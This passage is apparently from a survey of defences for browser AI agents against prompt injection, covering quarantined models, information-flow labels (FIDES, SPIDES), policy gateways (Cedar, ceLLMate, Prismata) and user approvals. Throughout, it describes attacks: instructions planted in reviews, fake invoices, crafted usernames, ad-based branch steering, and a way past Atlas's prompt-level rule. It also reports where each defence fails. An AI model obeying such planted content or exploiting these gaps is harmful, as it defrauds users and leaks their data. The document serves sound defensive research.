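Suppose a user asks an agent to buy the best-reviewed earbuds under £100. The agent's plan is to score each product's reviews, compare the averages and buy one pair of the earbuds with the highest average. If a review contains instructions to send an email or buy a second pair, the agent won't follow them, because the plan includes no email and only one purchase. But the review can still influence which earbuds the agent buys, because the user asked for a choice based on reviews.

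How much one review can change the result depends on whether the quarantined model reads the reviews together or separately. If it reads them together, a single planted instruction could make it report a perfect score. UCM has the model read each review separately, with no memory of the others, so a planted review can at most get five stars for itself. Added to 20 reviews that average three stars, it would raise the average to about 3.1. An attacker who wants a bigger effect has to post many fake reviews, as dishonest sellers already do.

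Having a separate, quarantined model read page content helps much less when a single answer from that model determines what the agent does. In an example from Nikolić and colleagues, a user asks an agent to add `stefan01` to a GitLab project. The search returns several masked usernames, and the agent asks the quarantined model whether each one is `stefan01`. An attacker could register a username that begins with "stefan" and continues with a message claiming to be the right person. If the model answers "true", the agent gives the attacker access to the project. Nikolić and colleagues suggest asking about all the candidates and treating more than one "true" as a sign of tampering.

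Foerster and colleagues use the term "branch steering" for the equivalent attack on a screen-based plan. Their plans include a routine for closing cookie banners, so they made an advertisement that looked like one. The agent followed a branch the planner had written, clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. Two extra checks, one against the page's code and one by other models, stopped some but not all versions of the attack. The many fallbacks that let a plan work on an unfamiliar screen also give an attacker more branches to choose from.

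The reported attack success rates mostly don't cover this problem. WASP's attackers try to add steps, such as deleting a project or creating an access token. Chow and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that only change a task's outcome, giving the example of a seller whose planted text gets the agent to buy a counterfeit. Baya's rate of zero is therefore little evidence that it would buy the right product. Zverev and colleagues included false data in their tests, and a small share of their attacks got past UCM.

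The harm depends on the task. A user who receives the wrong earbuds can often return them. With the fake invoice, however, a fixed plan would send the money to the attacker. A system like CaMeL could trace the account number to a stranger's email and stop the payment, but it would first have to identify the next click as a payment.

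## Tracking where data came from and where it may go

To stop the fake invoice, software needs a record that the account number came from a stranger's email, and that record must still exist when the agent types the number. To protect private data, it also needs a record of who may read each item. Information-flow control keeps both records by labeling each piece of data with its source and permitted readers, and updating the labels as data moves and combines. It then blocks actions that would violate the labels.

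### Labels and how they combine

Dorothy Denning's 1976 paper *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* set out a theory of how to control where data goes. Most computers at the time could control which files a program opened, but not where the contents went afterwards. Denning's model gives every piece of data a security class and defines which classes may flow into which others. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets the lowest class that both may flow into, called the least upper bound of their classes. A lattice is a set of classes in which every two have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound.

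In one of her examples, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records. A report based on someone's medical and financial records belongs to both categories, so the system may copy it only to places cleared for both.

An agent needs two kinds of label for its data. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and anything made partly from untrusted data is untrusted. The confidentiality label is a set of permitted readers, and when data from two sources are combined, only readers in both sets may see the result.

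Microsoft's *Information-flow control* (2026) gives an office example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with his unanswered email. One message, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but not yet allowed to know them. Once the agent has read both, the permitted readers of anything it writes are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the software blocks it from replying to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco in, the permitted readers would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could send the reply.

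Denning also showed that data can leak without being copied. Suppose a program contains the line `if a = 0 then b := 0`, and `b` starts out nonzero. Anyone who later sees `b` knows whether `a` was zero. She called this an implicit flow. An agent would cause one if it opened a clinic's booking page only when the user's test result was positive, because the visit would reveal the result.

### FIDES

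Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) applied this theory to agents in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. The simplest version keeps one label for the agent's whole context. After the agent reads a stranger's email, the software treats everything the model produces as untrusted, because it can't trace precisely which words influenced the output. This is safe, but the agent completes far fewer tasks. An ordinary agent running on GPT-4o completed 98.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks without these checks and 37.5% with them.

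Their system, FIDES, recovers some of the loss by combining labels with the dual-model pattern. It hides a tool's result behind a variable only if showing it would tighten the context's label, and leaves everything else visible. As in UCM, the planning model can query a quarantined model for an answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no. FIDES records that form in the label. A policy can then accept a yes-or-no answer based on a stranger's email, which gives the stranger at most one bit of influence, and reject free text from the same email.

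With its checks on, FIDES completed 52.5% of the banking tasks and 59% of the office tasks, where the ordinary agent with the same checks completed 37%. It did worse on travel bookings, partly because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. No attack in the benchmark broke the policies, while 152 succeeded against the ordinary agent without checks.

That zero depends on how Costa and colleagues assigned the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels covered every field those attacks used. In one task, the user asks the agent to change a password if a recent transaction looks suspicious. The agent judged by the amounts, which were labeled trusted, and changed the password without reading the descriptions. This broke no rule, even though whoever sends a payment chooses the amount as well as the description.

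FIDES also does not prevent implicit flows, in which an observer infers private information from the agent's choice of actions. It enforces explicit secrecy, which covers only the data an agent sends. Costa and colleagues consider it impractical to prevent implicit flows as well, since this would roughly mean that an agent could take no publicly visible action after reading anything private.

By June 2026 Microsoft had added prototypes of this tracking to its Agent Framework and, behind an experimental setting, to the coding assistant GitHub Copilot CLI. GitHub's server for agents can now label content from public repositories as untrusted and content from private ones as private. These tools can attach labels because the service behind them has specific information about the content it returns, whereas a web page normally comes with nothing more specific than its origin.

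### How SPIDES labels a page

SPIDES, the October 2026 design by Zverev and colleagues, relies on site operators to supply the missing labels. An operator can add two attributes to an element in the page's HTML. `data-ifc-integrity` marks it as trusted or untrusted, and `data-ifc-readers` lists who may read it. On the earbuds page, the shop would mark the review as untrusted and restrict the saved card to the user and the shop. An element without a label inherits one from the element that contains it, so operators need to label only a few elements. If none of the containing elements has a label either, SPIDES treats the element as trusted and public.

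The possible readers are the user and websites, with each site identified by its origin. FIDES can list individual people, but SPIDES can't.

An attacker could label their own page as trusted, so the user keeps a list of origins whose operators they trust. The list could start from a public database of site reputations. SPIDES ignores labels on sites that aren't on the list and treats all their content as untrusted and public. It treats the content as public because it assumes the user has accounts only on listed sites.

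The agent's context has a label too, which starts as trusted and public. The masking rule compares each piece of the page with it. SPIDES replaces a piece with a numbered placeholder in either of two cases:

- The context is trusted and the piece is untrusted.
- Someone who may read the context may not read the piece. In symbols, R(context) ⊄ R(piece), where R is the set of readers.

Playwright's page outlines often merge several elements into one line, so Zverev and colleagues modified Playwright to label each stretch of text separately. On a shop's page, SPIDES can then hide a stranger's review while keeping the shop's own text, "Latest review:", visible.

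The agent can send a hidden piece to a quarantined model, whose answer becomes another hidden variable, or call `inspect_variable` to read the piece itself. Reading an untrusted piece makes the context untrusted, and reading a piece that only some readers may see removes everyone else from the context's permitted readers. The context's label can only get stricter as the task goes on. Denning described computer systems of the 1970s that likewise never lowered the class of a running process.

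### The two policies

Before each action, SPIDES checks up to two policies. The trusted-action policy holds when neither the context nor the action's input contains untrusted data, including data in hidden variables. The permitted-flow policy holds when the destination site is a permitted reader of the context and of every hidden variable in the input. If the action fails the applicable check, SPIDES asks the user to approve it.

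The applicable check depends on what the action could do and whether the site is on the user's list.

| The agent's action | On a listed site | On any other site |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a page, waiting, switching tabs | Always allowed | Always allowed |
| Typing without submitting, filling in a form, choosing an option | Either policy is enough | Either policy is enough |
| Opening an address, clicking, pressing a key, submitting | Trusted action must hold | Either policy is enough |
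| Running its own code in the page | Always blocked | Always blocked |

SPIDES can't predict what a click will do. It also can't reliably detect whether the user is logged in, because a login may come from another company's sign-on service or from a cookie that several subdomains share. It therefore treats any click on a listed site as one that could use the user's account, and any click elsewhere as one that can at most send data out.

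For actions that only send data, one policy is enough, which security researchers call robust declassification. It allows private data to go to a new reader only if no untrusted content influenced the decision to send it. Users often want to share data with a new reader, for example when they give their address to a shop they haven't used before.

### The shop page step by step

When the agent opens the earbuds page, it receives this outline:

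```
heading "Aurora Buds, £79.00"
paragraph "Latest review: [var_2]"
paragraph "[var_3]"
```

If the user asked for these particular earbuds, the agent can click the buy button straight away. The context is still trusted, so SPIDES doesn't interrupt. The shop charges the saved card without the agent reading the card details.

Suppose the agent first inspects `var_3` to check which card the shop will charge. The last line becomes "Saved card ••4471", and the context's permitted readers narrow from everyone to the user and the shop. The context is still trusted and the review is still hidden, so the purchase goes ahead.

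If the agent inspects the review, it reads the planted instruction and may obey it. The context is then untrusted, so SPIDES asks the user before any further click on the shop, even one that buys the right earbuds. The instruction to send an email fails even earlier, because opening the user's webmail is an action on a listed site and also needs approval.

The table shows what the agent can do after each reveal, assuming it writes any text itself.

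| What the agent has revealed | Buy on the shop's page | Type into the shop's reply box | Type into a form on an unlisted site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The card | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The review | Asks the user | Allowed | Allowed |
| Both | Asks the user | Allowed | Asks the user |

An agent that has read both could type the card details into the reply box, because the shop is allowed to have them. It would still need approval to click the button that posts the reply.

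When a user asks the agent to buy the best-reviewed earbuds, the choice has to depend on what strangers wrote. UCM, the masking design, would let the agent use a score from the quarantined model and buy without asking the user. In SPIDES the score is untrusted, so once the agent reads it, the purchase needs the user's approval.

The same rules catch the fake invoice if the webmail operator labels messages properly. The agent can leave the email hidden, have the quarantined model extract the account number, and pass that variable to the bank's form. This last step violates the trusted-action policy because the number is untrusted, and the permitted-flow policy because the bank isn't among the email's permitted readers, so SPIDES asks the user.

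This attack looks harder to stop when it uses public data. A stranger could post a false account number in a comment under a charity appeal. Because anyone may read the comment, the agent is allowed to type the number into the bank's form. The agent then clicks "Pay" as a separate action. The context is still trusted and the click has no untrusted input of its own, so the written rules seem to allow the click unless the software tracks the label on the typed text. However, Zverev and colleagues promise that the arguments of a consequential action will derive only from trusted data. This case would be a good test of their public code.

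### MicroNet and the compromised model

To test SPIDES, Zverev and colleagues built MicroNet, a closed set of 28 linked websites with 470 pages, including a shop, a social network and a search engine. MicroNet has 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which move data between sites, and 56 attacks from all three attacker positions. Half of the attacks target unauthorised actions and half target private data. Fifty attacks plant an instruction, and the other six plant false data.

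When a planted instruction reaches the model that acts, the test software discards the model's response and substitutes a fixed series of clicks and keystrokes that would carry out the attack, so the model's own resistance doesn't affect the results. Zverev and colleagues ran everything five times with each of five models, two from OpenAI (the Sol and Terra versions of GPT-5.6) and three from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5). Each range below runs from the lowest model's result to the highest. Ranges in whole numbers combine the paper's separate rates for each kind of attack or task.

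| Defence | Attack success rate | Task completion rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57–96% | 58–91% |
| SOPGuard | 53.2–73.2% | 58–93% |
| UCM | 4.6–6.8% | 43–68% |
| SPIDES | 0% | 67.1–86.1% |

UCM stopped every planted instruction and failed only against false data, which got through 43% to 63% of the time depending on the model. Zverev and colleagues also tested an extension, UCM+, in which the quarantined model can return free text as long as the text stays hidden. UCM+ stopped all the attacks but completed fewer tasks than SPIDES, partly because its agent cannot read a hidden value when its next step depends on one.

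Two cases show how SPIDES differs from SOPGuard, which checks whether data crosses between origins. In one task, the agent compares a speaker's price on two sites, so it has to carry the product's name from one to the other. SOPGuard prompted for approval in all 25 runs, and SPIDES in four. In one attack, a direct message on a social network contains an instruction to copy the user's private recovery email into their public profile. The data never leaves the site, so SOPGuard didn't prompt for approval and the attack succeeded in all 25 runs, while SPIDES blocked it in every run.

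However, if the agent had read the message, it would have done so quite late. The permitted-flow policy lets the agent type the address into the profile, and SPIDES intervenes only when the agent clicks "Save changes". The design assumes that typing has no effect until someone submits the text, but many web applications save text as the user types. In a shared document on the same site, the disclosure would already have happened by then.

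SPIDES's 0% measures something different from the rates in a system card, because its rules block these attacks whatever the model does. The test mainly checks that the software applies those rules correctly, and a working implementation should score zero. The evidence on false data is more limited. The test software couldn't substitute an attacker's response in those tests, so the models generated their own responses. There were also only six scenarios, and repeating them doesn't show how SPIDES would handle others.

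SPIDES had a higher completion rate than the undefended agent with both Opus models, clearly with Opus 5.5 and barely with Opus 5. Part of this advantage arose because the provider's safety classifiers sometimes blocked attachments containing passwords or phishing messages, and SPIDES hid those attachments from the main model. A vendor could remove that part of the advantage by adjusting its classifiers.

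### The cost of labels that only tighten

Labels that only get stricter tend to spread until they cover everything, which *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) calls label creep. Once data is marked sensitive, so is everything it helps to produce. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an end state in which every label includes every source, so labels no longer distinguish anything. According to the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), label creep can make agents unusable without safe, automatic rules for relaxing labels.

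In SPIDES, creep shows up as requests for user approval, which averaged 1.84 per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. Someone whose SPIDES agent completes ten tasks a day would see about 18 requests. SOPGuard asks less often because it checks less, so these figures overstate its advantage. When Zverev and colleagues made every defence ask often enough to give the same guarantees, SPIDES generally completed the most tasks for a small number of approvals.

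Using a second model also costs more. An average task cost an estimated $0.37 to $1.42 with SPIDES, compared with $0.17 to $0.66 without a defence.

One way to limit label creep is to divide the work among several agents, so that what one reads doesn't affect the labels of the others. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* found that labels spread less when there are more agents, but the number of connections the software must monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests softer labels that estimate how much each source contributed to an output. These would probably reduce interruptions, but the estimates can be wrong, so the guardrail would become partly probabilistic.

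### Whether the labels are right

All of SPIDES's guarantees depend on honest and correct labels. On listed sites, it treats unlabeled content as trusted and public by default. If a shop adds a question-and-answer box to its product pages and forgets to label it, strangers can give the agent instructions through it. The opposite default would be safer, but on a site with few labels it would hide nearly everything and interrupt the user constantly.

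Zverev and colleagues compare labeling to adding accessibility information, which many operators already do. Outsiders could check some of the labels, since they are in the page's HTML and visible to anyone with an account. For example, they could quickly see whether a shop marks its reviews as untrusted. It is harder to check whether the reader lists match what the site does with the data on its own servers.

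Prismata, from Villa, Tan and colleagues, works out labels for individual elements from the structure of the page. This is evidence, at least for integrity, against Zverev and colleagues' argument that only the operator can supply such labels. For each button or link, Prismata gives a model only the user's task, the element and the elements that contain it. A review planted elsewhere on the page isn't part of that input, so it can't affect the decision about whether the task needs the button.

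The nested elements of a web page sometimes include a stranger's text, so Prismata works from the outside in and labels each layer before the model sees what is inside it. For example, it labels everything in a section headed "Reviews" as user content before the model reads any of it. No element can have a higher trust level than the one that contains it, a rule Villa and colleagues adapted from Kenneth Biba's 1977 integrity model. Ordinary code then removes or disables whatever the task doesn't need.

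Villa and colleagues sampled more than 90,000 pieces of untrusted content on over 1,500 popular sites. About 0.1% were in a chain with no earlier clue to warn the model. That figure measures how often a stranger's text could reach the labeling model. It doesn't include mistakes the model makes unprompted, and attackers can seek out the sites where the gap exists. In the main tests, on WebArena, the average attack success rate fell from 85.5% to 0.7%, while completion of ordinary tasks fell only from 29.9% to 26.6%.

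Prismata, however, has no labels for who may read what, and page structure offers little help in assigning them. For example, the layout of an account page doesn't show whether the user's address may go to a courier. The operator or the user therefore has to supply the confidentiality rules.

### Accounts, approvals and screenshots

The assumption that users have accounts only on listed sites will often be false, because most people have accounts they've forgotten about. If a user leaves an old pharmacy account off the list, SPIDES treats the prescriptions there as public and lets the agent click "Order" under the looser rule for unlisted sites. Including a malicious site on the list is worse, because its operator could mark the site's own instructions as trusted. In MicroNet, the list included every site where the user had an account, so the results don't reflect either mistake.

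The tests also assumed a user who never makes a mistake when approving requests. This simulated user approved everything in the ordinary runs and refused every attacker-influenced request in the attack runs, so any attack that reached the approval step counted as stopped. For the six false-data attacks, another model classified whether the attacker had influenced the request. Real users will do worse, so the 0% rate applies only to SPIDES combined with a perfect approver.

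SPIDES reads text outlines, but many browser agents work from screenshots. A page's HTML labels its elements, while a screenshot is just pixels, so an agent that receives one sees the review along with everything else. The software would have to cover the parts meant to be hidden before passing the image to the model. Villa and colleagues think the permissions in Prismata could be mapped onto screenshots in this way, but they haven't built it.

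The same team built MicroNet, designed SPIDES, the defence that did best on it, and wrote the labels SPIDES relied on. Every site had complete labels from people who understood how SPIDES would use them. A shop's web team working to a deadline would probably label its site less well. The benchmark and code are public, so others can rerun the tests, but testing SPIDES on a real site labelled by someone else would be more informative.

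### When nobody has misled the agent

If only the card has been revealed, SPIDES lets the agent type the card details into a form on a site the user has never listed. SPIDES allows this because the context and the card details are both still trusted, which is enough for sending data. Costa and colleagues reason that if no untrusted content influenced the agent, one can assume that it sent the data on purpose.

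But the purpose has to be the user's, and a model can misinterpret a request even without an attack. It might put the card number into a newsletter sign-up form, or attach last year's tax return when the user meant this year's invoice. If the context and the data being sent are both trusted, the trusted-action policy allows the action before the permitted-flow policy can block it. MicroNet doesn't measure how often such mistakes happen, because every leak it tests for starts with an attacker.

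Whether Alex's reply to Marco leaks the sales figures depends on the rule the software applies. Checking the readers of every message stops the leak. In the same article, however, Microsoft gives a sample policy for its Teams chat service that allows any message written in a trusted context. Under that policy, the agent could send Marco the figures if the software had labeled both colleagues' emails as trusted. SPIDES would also have trouble because it can't list Priya and Marco as separate readers when both are reachable through the same webmail site.

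Costa and colleagues describe a stricter design that would require both policies to be met whenever data leaves. Users would then have to approve every new recipient of anything private, including each new shop that needs a delivery address. The agent could still mention a diagnosis in a message about moving a meeting if the recipient were an HR manager who was allowed to know it.

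## Policies that can be enforced, and who writes them

A narrower permission could keep the agent from telling the HR manager about the diagnosis. For example, it could let the agent change a meeting's time but not write to anyone.

A permission like this is a policy, which is one or more rules about which actions an agent may take and under what conditions. The enforcement point is where software compares an action with the policy and allows or blocks it. The policy protects the user only if every action must go through this check, a requirement security engineers call complete mediation. Atlas lacked complete mediation on Amazon. Its code blocked the purchase button but didn't check messages to Amazon's shopping assistant, which could also place orders.

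### Rules in a prompt and rules in code

A developer can write "ask before sending a message" in the model's instructions, but other text the model reads may override that instruction. Atlas's rule about messages took this form, and Zenity's researchers got past it. The developer could instead enforce the rule in code, by making the program that sends messages block them until it has a record of the user's approval. A hijacked model could still try to send a message, but the program wouldn't send it without that record.

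AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, from Amazon's cloud business, describes a product that works this way for company agents, such as those in customer service. A gateway between the agent and its tools compares each call with rules in Cedar, a language Amazon developed for permissions. Two rules about refunds might look like this, slightly simplified:

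```
permit (action == ProcessRefund) when { refundAmount < 500 };
forbid (action == ProcessRefund) when { orderAge > 90 days };
```

Cedar blocks anything that no rule permits, and a `forbid` rule always overrides a `permit` rule. Under these two rules, the agent can refund $400 on last week's order but not $600, and it can't refund anything on an order from four months ago. Some conditions can use facts the model can't control, such as the customer's tier, which the gateway takes from a login token. When the gateway lists the available tools for the agent, it leaves out any that the rules always forbid.

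According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), security and compliance teams can write these rules without changing the agent's code. They can also write a rule in plain English. A model translates it into Cedar, and software checks the translation for errors such as contradictions. The rules cover only calls that pass through the gateway, so if the agent could also issue refunds by clicking in a browser, those refunds would bypass the rules.

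*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents another policy language for agents' tools. Languages like these suit tools with known effects, such as `ProcessRefund`, but a click has no fixed effect to write a rule about.

Restricting the agent's navigation doesn't solve this either. In *ceLLMate*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) discuss an attack on OpenAI's earlier agent, Operator, in which a planted instruction sent the agent to the user's account on the forum Hacker News. They found that even if the command that opens the site were blocked, an agent could search for Hacker News on DuckDuckGo and click the result.

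### Who could write the policy

On a phone, the maker of the operating system defines a list of permissions, and an app's developer chooses the ones the app needs. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a browser agent has no equivalent of that developer. It has only the user's request, which differs each time and is often vague. Its policy has at least five possible authors.

| Author | A rule this author might write | What the author may not know |
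|---|---|---|
| User | Spend no more than £80 | Which of the site's operations can spend money |
| Employer | Keep the agent off the payroll site | What an employee needs to do today |
| Site operator | Allow an order only below a chosen limit | What the user asked the agent to do |
| Browser maker | Pause before any payment | What each site's buttons do |
| A model that reads the task | Allow this basket and one order | What the user meant but didn't write |

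The people who write policies also have different interests. A shop wants to protect its customers from fraud, but it also wants them to buy more, so it might prefer broad permissions for an agent with a saved card. An employer may care more about its own data than about an employee's. Of the two systems described below, the one by Meng and colleagues relies on site operators for most of the policy writing, while Prismata, the Berkeley design, doesn't need them at all.

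### ceLLMate

Meng and colleagues built ceLLMate, a Chrome extension that checks the browser's requests to websites rather than the agent's clicks. A site's server usually changes something only when it receives a request, and requests have much more stable meanings than clicks. On GitLab, for example, submitting data to an address that ends in `ssh_keys` adds a new access key to the user's account.

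In ceLLMate, a person familiar with the site writes an agent sitemap, a file that maps the site's requests to named actions. Amazon's might list `ViewCart`, `UpdateCart` and `PlaceOrder`, each with the pattern of the matching request. The operator or a trusted third party then writes a library of policies that allow an action, deny it or allow it under a condition. One example policy allows `PlaceOrder` only if the total is below a limit. The order request doesn't contain the total, so ceLLMate reads it from the checkout page beforehand.

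Suppose a user asks the agent to check out their Amazon basket if it costs less than $50.

1. A model reads the request and lists the sites the task needs. If the request doesn't identify a site, ceLLMate grants no access.
2. For each site, the model chooses the smallest set of policies that covers the task and fills in values such as the $50 limit.
3. The user reviews the chosen policies, changes them if necessary and confirms them.
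4. The extension checks the requests from the agent's browser session against those policies. They stay the same unless the user changes them.

The model chooses the policy without access to any web pages, so a stranger's review can't influence the choice. The fixed policy also limits branch steering. The agent may still click an advertisement that imitates a cookie banner, but ceLLMate blocks the resulting request if it falls outside the policy.

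An agent limited to orders under $50 could still place two orders of $49, so ceLLMate can also count orders and block any after the first. The agent might also change a quantity and check out before the page updates the total. To prevent this, Meng and colleagues slow the agent down when it makes changes in quick succession.

The ceLLMate study tested enforcement on two GitLab tasks, commenting on an issue and upvoting one. Twelve scripts simulated a completely hijacked agent, attempting actions such as deleting a project or creating an access token. ceLLMate blocked all 12. As with SPIDES, this mainly shows that the code applies its rules correctly, because every attack needed an action the policy didn't allow. The study left out the same benchmark's Reddit attacks, which mostly use ordinary comments for phishing or harassment. A policy that lets the agent comment would not block those comments.

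The slowdown was small. A sequence of GitLab pages took 7.25% longer to load with 100 sitemap entries and 15% longer with 300, and an agent usually spends more time waiting for its model.

ceLLMate doesn't achieve complete mediation on every site. Many sites send live updates through WebSockets, connections that stay open and often carry data in a format specific to the site, and ceLLMate doesn't check these. If an online document saves its text this way, the agent could change it without passing the check. If the sitemap is missing an action, protection for that action falls back to whatever the agent had before. ceLLMate might also have missed the order that Atlas placed through Amazon's shopping assistant. The browser sent the assistant a chat message, and Amazon's systems did the rest, so the sitemap would have to list chatting with the assistant as an action of its own.

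Adoption is probably the larger obstacle. Meng and colleagues wrote GitLab's sitemap by hand, covering 51 operations. They compare the work to documenting a site for programmers. They don't expect sites to build special tools for agents soon, because encrypted connections took about two decades to reach a majority of websites. The same history gives reason to doubt that most operators will publish sitemaps. Outsiders could write the sitemaps instead, as the maintainers of EasyList do with filters for ad blockers, but they would have to notice whenever a site changed.

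### Prismata

Prismata turns the labels it derives from a page's structure into permissions, so it can restrict an agent on a site without any work by the site's operator. It evaluates each button, link and form field by its path, the chain of containers from the top of the page to that element. In a step called the action gate, a model checks whether the task needs the element. In a separate layer-by-layer check, a model classifies each part of the path by who wrote it: the site's developer, one of its users, a hosted seller or an outside party such as an advertiser. A box headed "Reviews", for example, acts as a trust boundary, and nothing inside it can have more permissions than the box.

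Another model reads only the user's task and decides which kinds of authors the agent needs content from. Cancelling a subscription, for instance, shouldn't require anything written by other customers or advertisers, so Prismata would hide that content from the agent.

Each element then gets the lower of the permissions assigned by the action gate and the layer-by-layer check. Ordinary code enforces the result and rejects any action aimed at a disabled element. The agent can't get around the check by running its own code in the page, because it has no command for doing so.

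Suppose the review on the earbuds page tells the agent to change the user's password. The review isn't on the path to the account settings, so it can't affect the gate's decision that buying earbuds doesn't require those settings. The button for replying to the review is a harder case because its path may contain the reviewer's words. But that path also passes through the "Reviews" box, which Prismata has already made read-only or removed.

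The method cannot cleanly handle a button when the path to it includes untrusted text and nothing earlier on the path identifies that text as untrusted. In Villa and Tan's survey of more than 1,500 sites, only 1,086 pieces of untrusted content had something below them that an agent could click or fill in. Of those, 94 had no earlier sign that the content was untrusted, and they account for the gap of about 0.1%.

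Villa and Tan reduce the figure further, to 0.017%, by excluding the 79 cases that were ordinary links, since following a link on a well-built site shouldn't change anything. Not every site is built that way, and Trail of Bits used a link to sign a user in to an attacker's account. Language models also helped find the untrusted content and the earlier signs, so the count could miss cases the models failed to detect.

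Attack success fell from 85.5% to 0.7% in tests with three kinds of attack, all of them pop-ups that imitated advertisements. An attack counted as successful if the agent interacted with the malicious content, whether or not further harm followed. These tests probably favour Prismata, because few tasks require an advertisement and Prismata can usually remove the whole pop-up. An instruction planted in a review that the user has asked the agent to read would be a harder test.

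Prismata lowered ordinary task completion from 29.9% to 26.6%, a loss of about one in nine of the tasks the agent could otherwise complete. The agent ran on a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, and it is hard to predict how much a stronger agent would lose. During attacks, Prismata raised completion from 4.5% to 23.0% because the pop-ups no longer distracted the agent. For a set of 20 tasks, model costs rose from $1.11 to $1.62 even with saved labels, and the time spent on model requests increased about two and a half times.

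Villa and Tan also had an expert label 20 pages, which took about an hour per page. The expert would have allowed 98.7% of the elements that the most cautious model left available to the agent, but the model withheld 17% of the elements the expert would have allowed. Villa and Tan acknowledge that good averages can hide a single error on an important button.

An outside auditor could read a published ceLLMate sitemap and test whether it matches the site. Prismata's permissions depend on a model's judgment about a particular task and page, so the auditor would need records of what it allowed each time.

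### What employers can set in Chrome

Google already gives employers some control over Chrome's agent. Auto browse launched for consumers, but administrators can now turn it on for eligible business accounts. Google's *Gemini in Chrome*, a help page for administrators, lists three policies that control it. `GeminiActOnWebSettings` is the general setting, while `GeminiActOnWebAllowedForURLs` and `GeminiActOnWebBlockedForURLs` apply to particular web addresses. Changes to Chrome settings usually take effect within minutes but can take up to 24 hours to reach everyone.

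With these settings, an employer could keep auto browse away from the payroll system. But a list of addresses can't let an agent read a record while stopping it from deleting that record if both happen on the same page. ceLLMate could make that distinction if the site had a sitemap.

Chrome's paid business version adds rules about data. Berschadski writes that an agent can't access or export anything the employee using it isn't authorised to. This rule doesn't help when a planted instruction makes the agent misuse access that the employee does have, as someone in payroll would. Employers can also restrict browser extensions, which would help ceLLMate because its guarantees assume that no other extension interferes with its requests.

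An employee's agent may be subject to rules from an employer, a browser maker and a website at the same time. Cedar's treatment of `forbid` suggests a simple way to combine these rules, in which any author can remove a permission and no other author can restore it. A malicious or careless author then can't widen the agent's access. But an overly strict rule from any author can stop a legitimate task.

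### Whether the policy matches what the user meant

Software can enforce a policy perfectly even when the policy is wrong. Meng and colleagues measured part of this problem with 209 tasks on shopping, travel and code-hosting sites. Two researchers agreed on the smallest correct set of policies for each task, and three models then tried to choose the same set. Each model was right more than 94% of the time in every category.

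Some of the errors made the policy too narrow. When asked to create a board of summer clothes and rename it, a model left out the permission to rename. Other errors gave the agent access it didn't need. When asked to put a sofa costing less than $300 on a new wishlist, a model chose a permission for the shopping basket, apparently because it had a price limit. Users are likely to notice a policy that is too narrow because the agent gets stuck, but they may never notice one that is too broad unless an attacker uses the extra permission.

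The models did somewhat worse when they also had to fill in a value, such as a price or quantity. They got both the policies and the values right on 26 to 31 of 32 such shopping tasks. ceLLMate shows the user these choices before the task starts, so its safety depends partly on the user spotting errors.

The 94% figure measures agreement with the researchers' choice from a ready-made library of permissions, which may be too coarse. For the GitLab task of commenting on one issue, the correct choice was permission to read and write issues. For a nearly identical task, Christodorescu and colleagues describe a minimal policy that allows only one page and one comment box. The library's permission seems to let a hijacked agent write on other issues, yet the test counts it as entirely correct.

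Policies also become harder to choose once a task is under way. After the agent has posted its comment on issue 745, the user might ask for a summary of the issue. Christodorescu and colleagues note that clearing the agent's memory and choosing a new policy would be safe, but the agent would forget what it had learned. If the model chooses the new policy from everything the agent has read, a stranger's text can influence that choice.

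A model could also choose a policy using only the user's messages, as ceLLMate's does. This should work for "summarise issue 745", but not for "now fix the other bug he mentions", because only the page identifies the bug. ceLLMate currently handles single requests and leaves multi-turn conversations to future work.

Even the user's first request may contain text written by someone else. If a user pastes in an email and asks the agent to deal with it, ceLLMate would treat the pasted text as trusted. The user's confirmation is then the only check on a policy that the email's sender may have influenced. If the request is obviously vague, such as an order to follow the commands on a website, ceLLMate refuses access, which is safe but doesn't much help a user who wants the agent to handle an inbox.

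### Attacks within the permitted scope

Even when a policy is as narrow as the task allows, an attacker can misuse the permissions it grants. Fake reviews can influence which earbuds the agent buys without the agent doing anything forbidden, and Villa and Tan exclude such reviews from the attacks Prismata is meant to stop. Meng and colleagues don't check what the agent writes in comments that the policy lets it post, so a hijacked agent could put private information there.

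Zverev and colleagues criticise ceLLMate for not tracking whether a stranger's text influenced a permitted request. In the fake invoice example, a policy might let the agent make one payment of up to £500 from the user's bank account. If the attacker asks for £480, the payment satisfies the policy, even though the account number came from the attacker's email.

Tracking where the account number came from would reveal the problem. A policy that limits payments to people the user has paid before would also stop this payment, without any tracking. That policy would work well for rent and regular bills, but it would block the first payment to a new plumber unless the user approved it.

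## User approval and delegated authority

Most of the designs above ask the user when a rule blocks something the user might want, such as the first payment to a new plumber. SPIDES asks nearly twice per completed task. The user then becomes part of the trusted computing base, because one careless click can break the guarantee.

### What an approval has to convey

Suppose the agent has filled in the bank's payment form with the account number from the fake invoice. A prompt that reads "Allow the agent to continue?" gives the user no way to catch the fraud. A better prompt would show the payee, the account number and the amount, and that the number came from an email sent by someone the user has never paid. It would also show whether the bank can reverse the payment and whether approval covers later payments.

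Most of the evidence on this subject comes from coding agents, whose approval requests are often unclear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which draws on 290 reports about agents and files, found that approval prompts show commands rather than their effects. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. A browser agent's request to click button `e12` would be no clearer. A sitemap like ceLLMate's could help by letting the browser describe the same click as placing an order for £79.

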